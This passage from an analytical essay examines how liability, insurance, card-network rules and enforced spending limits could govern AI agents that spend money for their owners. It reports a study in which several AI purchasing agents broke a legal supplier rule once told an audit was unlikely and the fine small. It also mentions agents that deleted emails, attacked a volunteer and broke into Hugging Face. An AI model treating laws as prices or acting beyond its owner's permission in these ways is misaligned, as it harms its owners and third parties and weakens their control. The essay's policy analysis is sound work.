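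The main question about compulsory insurance for agents is whether insurers can tell a careful owner from a careless one. At present, insurers often don't know that the agent exists. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary business policies cover most of the risk from agents without pricing it, which the industry calls "silent coverage". The premium then cannot depend on how the owner runs the agent, which is when insurance makes people careless. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

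Insurers have begun to respond by excluding AI from their policies. Exclusions end the free cover, but they also leave an owner like Ben with $20,000 and no insurer again. A law requiring insurance while insurers were excluding AI would in effect prohibit many people from running agents.

Researchers and companies are trying to help insurers see how careful an agent's owner is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers test agents before covering them, as some already do with computer security, and use the scores in place of the accident statistics they lack. Its lead author works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has a stake in the idea. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to estimate losses based on what an agent does, where it works and which customers it could harm. *Acting with AI* (2026) would use records of an agent's interactions to set premiums,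 with discounts for systems that have safeguards, and warns that insurance alone would encourage carelessness. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) notes that ElevenLabs launched an insured AI voice agent in February 2026.

Two obstacles remain even if insurers can observe how much care owners take. Agents change so quickly that last year's losses are a poor guide to next year's. And more than 80% of deployments depend on three companies' models, according to Trout and colleagues, so one fault could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. An insurer that could not pay them would itself be judgment-proof. This has happened in coal mining, where well-funded insurers left as the industry declined. Indemnity National came to underwrite about 70% of West Virginia's bonds for restoring mined land, and in 2020 the state decided not to collect on one large operator's bonds because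 that would probably have bankrupted the insurer.

For the largest risks, some people look to the way nuclear accidents are insured. Participants in the Washington panel that Keith reported discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on insurance and liability for nuclear accidents. Trout and colleagues suggest a government-backed fund shared by the leading AI developers. These proposals concern disasters and would do little about a ticket agent.

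### When it pays not to look

Rules based on fault can reward an owner for knowing less. Suppose a company considers paying someone $500 a month to read its agent's logs. That person might find that the agent has been trying passwords on other people's websites. The company would then have to fix the agent or risk being found reckless. If nobody read the logs, a claimant would have much less evidence that the company was at fault. The AI Agent Accountability Act could have this effect on operators, since it would make them liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage.

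*Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper on how poorly agency law fits AI, warns that providers facing liability might throw away logs, keep records in separate departments, or divide a system among several countries and legal roles. The paper also predicts that providers will ask users to approve actions afterwards, so that a harmful result looks like the user's own decision.

American criminal law generally treats a person who suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it as if she had known. This rule does not cover an owner who never thought to check. The bill's "had reason to know" test for developers is stronger, because never having checked may not excuse a developer. Courts could also presume fault when a company has no logs, which would make keeping them the safer choice.

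Strict liability removes an owner's incentive to stay ignorant of what her agent does, because she owes the same damages whatever she knew. If reading the agent's logs prevents more harm than it costs, she gains by reading them. But she still avoids paying if nobody can identify her, so she may want to delete any log that leads back to her. Payment records can help identify her, because the bank, the card network and the merchant each keep their own, and she cannot delete those.

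### Whether strict liability makes people careless

Strict liability rewards a company for testing its agent, even though no court asks whether it did, because testing reduces accidents and so reduces the damages the company owes. In Ben's case, testing cuts the expected payout from $10,000 to $2,000. Some members of the IMDA working group objected that strict liability would treat a company that tested its agent thoroughly the same as one that did not. That is true only after an accident, when both would owe the full damages.

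The group's other worry, that users who never pay will stop being careful, is better founded. Shavell argues more generally that victims have no financial reason to protect themselves if someone else always compensates them in full. The usual remedy is to excuse the defendant from liability if the victim was careless. Company Y might not have to compensate a user who ignored a clear warning and gave the agent the passwords to all her accounts. Courts would then have to decide some of the questions of fault that strict liability is meant to avoid, but it is much easier to establish whether a user ignored a warning than what went wrong in a model's training.

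Compensation is also rarely complete. A user who gets her money back has still lost an afternoon to phone calls and forms, and that gives her some reason to set a spending limit.

### Why the agent is not deterred

Liability works on people because they have something to lose. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of an estate agent whose client asks him to describe a house with a crack in it as "well-maintained". He may refuse because he could lose his licence or face a lawsuit. An AI agent has no licence or savings to lose. It may also refuse, but only if its developer trained it to or put a filter around it.

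Liability can change an agent's behaviour only if a person responds by changing the agent's training, its instructions or the limits on what it can do. Aaron Rieke, a former official of the Federal Trade Commission, told the Washington panel that "the lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company".

An owner might try to pass on the incentive by telling the agent what a mistake would cost. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested something close to this in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* They had 12 AI models each act as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company, with instructions to be cost-conscious, and asked for printer toner. The company's legal department had added a note that the state now required purchases over $1,000 to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

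When the note stated the rule but no penalty, ten of the 12 models chose a certified supplier every time. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, five models still complied every time, but the other seven complied less often. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4's from 100% to 48%.

The models that switched were right on a strict calculation, because the fine exactly equalled the saving and the company would probably never pay it. They behaved like the owner in Shavell's model, who weighs the cost of obeying against the expected payout. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of day-care centres in which a fine for late pickups led to more of them, apparently because parents saw it as a price.

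Raising the penalty did not reliably lead models to choose a certified supplier. In another version, the note said that the rule was not mandatory and the models were free to choose, but that an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. This probably made the cheap supplier a bad deal for the company. Four models chose a certified supplier every time, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 18% of runs. Because the note also described the rule as optional, this version does not isolate the effect of the larger fine.

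The experiment covers only one simulated purchase, and anyone can download ten of the 12 models it tested, so the strongest commercial systems may behave differently. The results still suggest that owners may weaken a legal rule by describing it to an agent as a risk of being fined.

Two other experiments found different effects of punishment. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), AI agents played a game in which each decided how much to contribute, and in one version players could penalize one another. Penalties keep contributions up among human players, but they slightly lowered contributions among the AI agents. *Law in Silico* (2025) had a model play the inhabitants of real countries, which were identified only by letters, and found that simulated crime fell as the stated punishments became more severe. Because the model was portraying people who could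 go to prison, the result is evidence that it had learned how people respond to punishment, but it is little evidence of how an agent buying toner responds to a fine on its owner.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic meet every condition in Ben's case. They are publicly known, they can pay large judgments, and they can take effective precautions by retraining an agent or shutting it down. The model predicts that they would take care, and they took more care after incidents involving their agents in 2026 by pausing some of their training and changing their safeguards.

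That does not show that fear of liability caused the pauses. There is some evidence that it did, since OpenAI cited the model it held back when it answered the nonprofit's lawsuit, so its precautions are already useful to it in court. However, the damages from the known incidents are probably small compared with the cost of halting training. Hugging Face repelled the attack, according to the account given at the Washington panel. If fear of liability did cause the pauses, it was more likely fear of a much larger accident later, or of new laws.

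Publicity is at least as good an explanation. The attack led to press coverage, Senate hearings and bills that would increase penalties for companies whose agents commit crimes. A company that visibly pauses can argue that it does not need to be forced. Industry executives also signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House in September.

Customers may have mattered too. Shavell notes that if customers understand a product's risks, they will pay less for a dangerous one, which gives its maker a reason to improve it even without lawsuits. Business customers do seem to react to risk. In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of concerns about errors and malfunctions. A company that wants those customers to give its agents passwords and payment cards has good reason to reassure them.

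The simplest explanation is that the companies were alarmed by what their agents had done and did not want it to happen again. No public evidence shows how much each of these motives mattered, and they probably worked together.

Lawsuits, bad press and lost customers only threaten an owner whose name is known. The operator of MJ Rathbun was anonymous, so had none of these to fear, and left the agent running for six days after it attacked Scott Shambaugh. One anonymous operator and two famous companies are too few to prove anything, but the contrast between them is what we would expect if identification matters. Neither case helps much in predicting what an owner like Ben would do. His name may be on every payment, but he has only $20,000, no press coverage and few customers to lose.

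## Limits that do not depend on the owner

Even if the threat of a lawsuit doesn't make Ben careful, his card issuer can decline his AI ticket agent's payments. Banks, card networks and wallet software handle a payment before it reaches the seller, and each can refuse to pass it on.

If a bank enforces a limit on an agent's spending, an owner who never looks at her agent still has some protection. But an owner who doesn't understand her agent may choose a bad limit, such as $5,000 for a $400 flight "to be safe", so she needs a bank or provider to choose a sensible one for her.

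### Six limits on a runaway agent

The faulty agent from the earlier calculation makes 40 payments of $5 a minute and spends $72,000 in the six hours before its owner notices. The table shows how much it would spend in that time with each limit applied on its own.

| Limit | Spent in six hours |
|---|---|
| None | $72,000 |
| Spending cap of $500 a day | $500 |
| Speed limit of ten payments an hour | $300 |
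| List of approved merchants | $72,000 if the merchant is on the list, otherwise nothing |
| Payments become final after 24 hours | $72,000 pending, all of which someone could still cancel |
| Credential expires after one hour | $12,000 |
| Issuer freezes the card after 20 minutes | $4,000 |

The spending cap stops the agent after two and a half minutes, but it blocks every useful payment for the rest of the day. A cap on each payment would not have helped, since $5 is a small sum. The speed limit has the opposite weakness, because it would allow a single payment of $9,800 for seven boilers. A careful bank would therefore combine the two.

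An approved-merchant list is most useful against theft, because a criminal who hijacks an agent usually wants to send the money somewhere new, which the list prevents. It does not stop an agent that keeps reordering from its usual shop. An expiring credential protects against forgotten agents, such as one that an employee set up before leaving the company.

Delaying a payment helps only if someone is allowed to cancel it during the delay and has a reason to check it. Card payments already take days to settle, but the issuer commits itself when it approves the purchase, so a customer who wants the money back has to return the goods or dispute the charge. A bank could instead hold an agent's first payment to any new payee for a day and message the owner, but the payment would still go through if the owner ignored the message.

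Someone has to notice the problem before a freeze can happen, but it does not have to be the owner. Issuers already run software that looks for odd patterns, such as 40 payments a minute.

### Keeping the limit out of the agent's reach

Like the landlord's $1,500 ceiling on repairs, a spending limit is dependable only if software outside the agent enforces it.

Wang (2026), in *AESP*, proposes a way to do this for digital-currency wallets. Ordinary code runs eight checks before it signs a payment:

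- the size of the payment
- the time of day
- the receiving address
- the blockchain
- the type of operation
- whether this is the first payment to that recipient
- the balance that would remain
- the budget

A payment that fails any check goes to the owner's device for approval. Raising a limit requires her fingerprint or another biometric check, and she can freeze any agent at any time.

The code reads the amount and recipient from the payment it is about to sign and disregards what the agent claims they are. The agent also cannot edit the budget records. These protections work only if the agent cannot reach the signing key without going through the checks. Wang states that the guarantee is void if the agent can call the signing functions directly. The design exists as working code, but the paper gives only a plan for testing it against attacks, with no results.

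Other designs keep reusable credentials away from the agent. Zhou and Zhang describe one in which the user approves a standard description of an operation, and a custodian that holds the credentials carries out exactly that operation. Each of these designs protects an owner who stops watching, but the owner or her wallet provider still has to install it and choose the figures.

### What Visa and Mastercard require

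Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Visa's public rulebook now explicitly covers such payments. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, reports that the rules require identity checks that follow Visa's specifications and a token that Visa issues for the purpose.

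Visa's developer documentation shows how this works for a company that offers a shopping agent:

1. The company applies to Visa, enters its agent in a registry and passes a certification stage before it can handle real payments.
2. A customer adds her card. Visa gives the company a token, and the company does not keep the card number.
3. Her bank may ask for further proof that she is the cardholder, such as a code by text message or a phone call.
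4. She sets up a passkey, a cryptographic login tied to her own phone or computer.
5. She approves a purchase instruction, and the agent asks Visa for a payment credential to carry it out. Visa checks the agent's signature at this point.

If the passkey setup fails, the company cannot create a purchase instruction for the cardholder unless Visa has approved its service to run without a passkey. The token is tied to one agent, so cancelling it does not have to affect the card itself.

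These steps mostly establish who is paying and through which agent. The limits come from the customer's instructions. PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents 'Intelligent Commerce' Superpowers* reports that users can set dollar limits, merchant categories or requests for approval, and that these load into Visa's payment processing network. A law-firm analysis on Mondaq lists the duties of the agent's provider as authenticating the user's instruction, enforcing controls that match what the user delegated, and keeping records. A provider that complies probably avoids fines from the network, but its customers can still sue it.

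Mastercard's public operating rules did not mention agents when FBT Gibbons compared the two networks. Mastercard sets its conditions through its products instead. In June 2026 it launched Agent Pay for Machines, for payments that software makes automatically, by card or in stablecoins. Every agent must have a credential, and companies can set spending limits that are "programmatically enforced".

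In both systems the customer sets the spending limit. If she authorizes $5,000 for a $400 flight, the network will enforce a limit of $5,000. The requirements also apply only to agents that enrol. An agent that types a saved card number into a shop's checkout page bypasses every step listed above, leaving only the issuer's ordinary credit limit and fraud checks.

### An issuer that offers to pay for agent errors

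American Express has promised to cover some purchases that stay within the limits but are not what the customer asked for. It announced the protection on 14 April 2026, along with a set of tools for developers (Fortune, 2026). It is well placed to offer this because it both runs a card network and issues cards on it.

American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes protection against agent errors on the company's US credit cards. The agent must be registered with American Express and must have sent it a statement of what the customer wanted, which the customer has authenticated. A purchase counts as an error if it departs from that statement. The customer must first try to return the goods, where possible, and American Express then covers the full price and other reasonable costs.

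Under these terms, the woman whose agent spent $400 on flowers instead of $50 would have a strong claim. The buyer of the size 10 running shoes would have a weak one, since she never mentioned her size. American Express can also refuse claims where the request was subjective, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples.

In May 2026, American Express still described its protection against incorrect AI purchases as something it would offer "in the future", and its specification for registering agents was unfinished. Kiplinger, however, says American Express is the only card provider currently offering such protection.

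The promise could affect control of agents as well as refunds. Under Regulation E, a bank loses nothing when a customer's agent overspends with credentials she gave it, so the bank has little financial reason to stop the agent. An issuer that pays for such mistakes has a reason to reject unreliable agents and keep limits low. American Express can still suspend or limit agent purchases at any time.

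### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Securities regulators faced the same problem with automated trading and decided that knowing who was behind an order was not enough. The best-known failure is Knight Capital's, an American broker that traded in large volumes for retail investors. The figures here come from the order the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued against the firm in October 2013.

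Knight installed new trading code in the days before 1 August 2012, but a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function Knight had stopped using years earlier but never deleted. When the market opened and customers' orders arrived with the switch on, the eighth server ran the old function. That function no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders.

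While trying to fill 212 small customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, covering more than 397 million shares. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock and owing about $3.15 billion of stock it had sold without owning. It lost over $460 million.

Knight was a registered broker and its identity was attached to every trade, so everyone knew whose orders they were. But its own staff could not work out what was happening. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent employees 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old function, but staff did not treat such messages as alerts. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began to run the old function too.

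The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of accident in 2010. The market access rule applies to brokers that send orders to an exchange, for themselves or for customers. Automated controls must check each order before it reaches the exchange and reject it if:

- it would take the customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital limit set in advance
- its price or size is clearly wrong
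- it appears to duplicate another order

The limit applies to each customer's combined orders. The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a broker cannot simply rely on a customer's promise to check its own orders. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

Knight Capital had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades piled up, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. If the limit had worked, the trading would have stopped almost at once. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule.

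A similar rule for agents would require whoever connects an agent to the payment system to set limits in advance and enforce them itself. Visa's requirements already do part of this, but they are private rules that apply only to its own network.

### Where the comparison with trading fails

Stock exchanges accept orders only from brokers, so a rule that binds brokers covers every order. Card issuers play a similar role in card networks, since every card has an issuer, but digital currency has no such intermediary.

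Trading errors of this kind are also easy to recognize by size. Knight's positions were thousands of times larger than its limit, and a computer could detect that without any information about the companies whose shares Knight was buying. But most agent mistakes look like ordinary purchases, as the landlord's needless repairs did.

A broker also has more reason to set limits than a bank whose customer bears the loss, because the broker may have to cover the trades of a customer who cannot pay for them. But a legal duty to have controls works only if someone tests them. The rule did not protect Knight, which had been subject to it for a year.

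### One cap for twenty agents

The market access rule sets a limit for each customer. This addresses a weakness already seen in AP2's budgets, which each cover a single authorization. Suppose Nadia resells trainers and runs 20 agents, each with its own virtual card and a cap of $500 a day. A bad update makes all of them buy as much as they can. Every cap works, but Nadia still spends $10,000 that day. Holding her to $500 requires a cap on her total spending, so someone has to know that the 20 agents are hers.

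Traceability supports control here, because the cap works better when the bank can link more of Nadia's cards to her. If it can link all 20, it can add up their spending and decline any payment that would exceed the cap. Without the link, it treats the cards as belonging to 20 separate customers, each within their limit.

| Where the $500 cap applies | Most the 20 agents can spend in a day |
|---|---|
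| To each agent | $10,000 |
| To Nadia at each bank, with her agents spread over four banks | $2,000 |
| To Nadia across all banks | $500 |
| To each account holder, when 20 other people hold the accounts for her | $10,000 |

The last row is another case of a nominal principal. If Nadia pays 20 students $100 each to open accounts, she gets around the cap for $2,000, and every account leads to a real person with valid documents. To catch this, the bank would need a control test, such as the surprise request to pause an agent.

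Adding up the spending is also difficult when requests arrive together. If all 20 agents ask to spend $500 in the same second, and the bank checks each request against a total that is still zero, all 20 pass. To prevent this, the bank has to set aside the money for one request before it checks the next. Wang's design does this, and Zhou and Zhang note that the guarantees of one system for limiting agents' combined actions hold only if it decides on requests one at a time.

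A cap across all banks would need a shared record of what each person's agents spend. Banks already share credit information, so this is possible, but the record would reveal a good deal about people's lives. The cap would also have to allow for honest uses. If Nadia resells trainers through twenty agents, a shared limit of $500 leaves $25 for each, which is too little. Her bank might instead give her $2,000 in total and keep $500 as the cap for any one agent. A large company might need a limit in the millions, and could still escape it by moving its agents to subsidiaries unless the bank counted the whole group as one customer.

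### What payment limits do not reach

Nobody has to approve a payment from a wallet whose owner holds the keys. Software such as Wang's can impose limits, but only if the owner installs it and does not give the agent the keys directly. The company that issues a stablecoin can often freeze tokens. FBT Gibbons points out that most issuers do this only when a court or the authorities request it, after the money has moved, and that consumers have no standard right to ask for it. Such a freeze may help recover stolen money.

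A limit can also fail when the agent earns its own money. In Kiplinger's article, Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity company Nametag, advises people to give an agent a separate account with a small balance. This works well if the owner is the only source of money. If she deposits $200 but the agent earns $2,000 a day by selling data to other programs, her small deposit no longer limits its spending, although a daily cap on outgoing payments still would. Self-sovereign agents have both problems, since they earn their own money and no human can access their keys.

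Many of the harms described earlier involved no payment that a bank could have declined. Yue's agent deleted emails, MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Freezing every account involved would not have stopped any of these.

Finally, whoever can freeze an agent can freeze it by mistake. Such mistakes could be common even in a system that meets Wang's targets, which are to block at least 90% of unauthorized payments and to block or query no more than 5% of legitimate ones. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments and 10 are unauthorized. A system that barely meets both targets stops 9 of the 10 and holds up about 500 legitimate payments. An owner who has to review 500 legitimate payments to find 9 unauthorized ones is likely to start approving them without looking, as Claude Code's users did.

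Card issuers already block some purchases by legitimate agents. Many online card payments go through 3-D Secure, in which the issuer's software analyses up to 150 details of the shopper's device and behaviour. An agent in a data centre does not type or touch a screen, so, according to FBT Gibbons, the software tends to require proof that a human is there, such as a code sent by text message. The agent cannot supply it and the purchase fails. Some issuers are much stricter than others, so the same agent may be able to pay with one card but not another.

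The harm from a mistaken freeze depends on what the agent was doing. If a cold night breaks 30 boilers, the landlord's agent will make a burst of large payments to firms it rarely uses, as a hijacked agent would. If the bank freezes the account, 30 flats go without heating, and the landlord may find out late because she has not read a tenant's message in months. She could reduce the risk by agreeing a higher emergency limit with the bank in advance and giving the bank a phone number that someone will answer at night.
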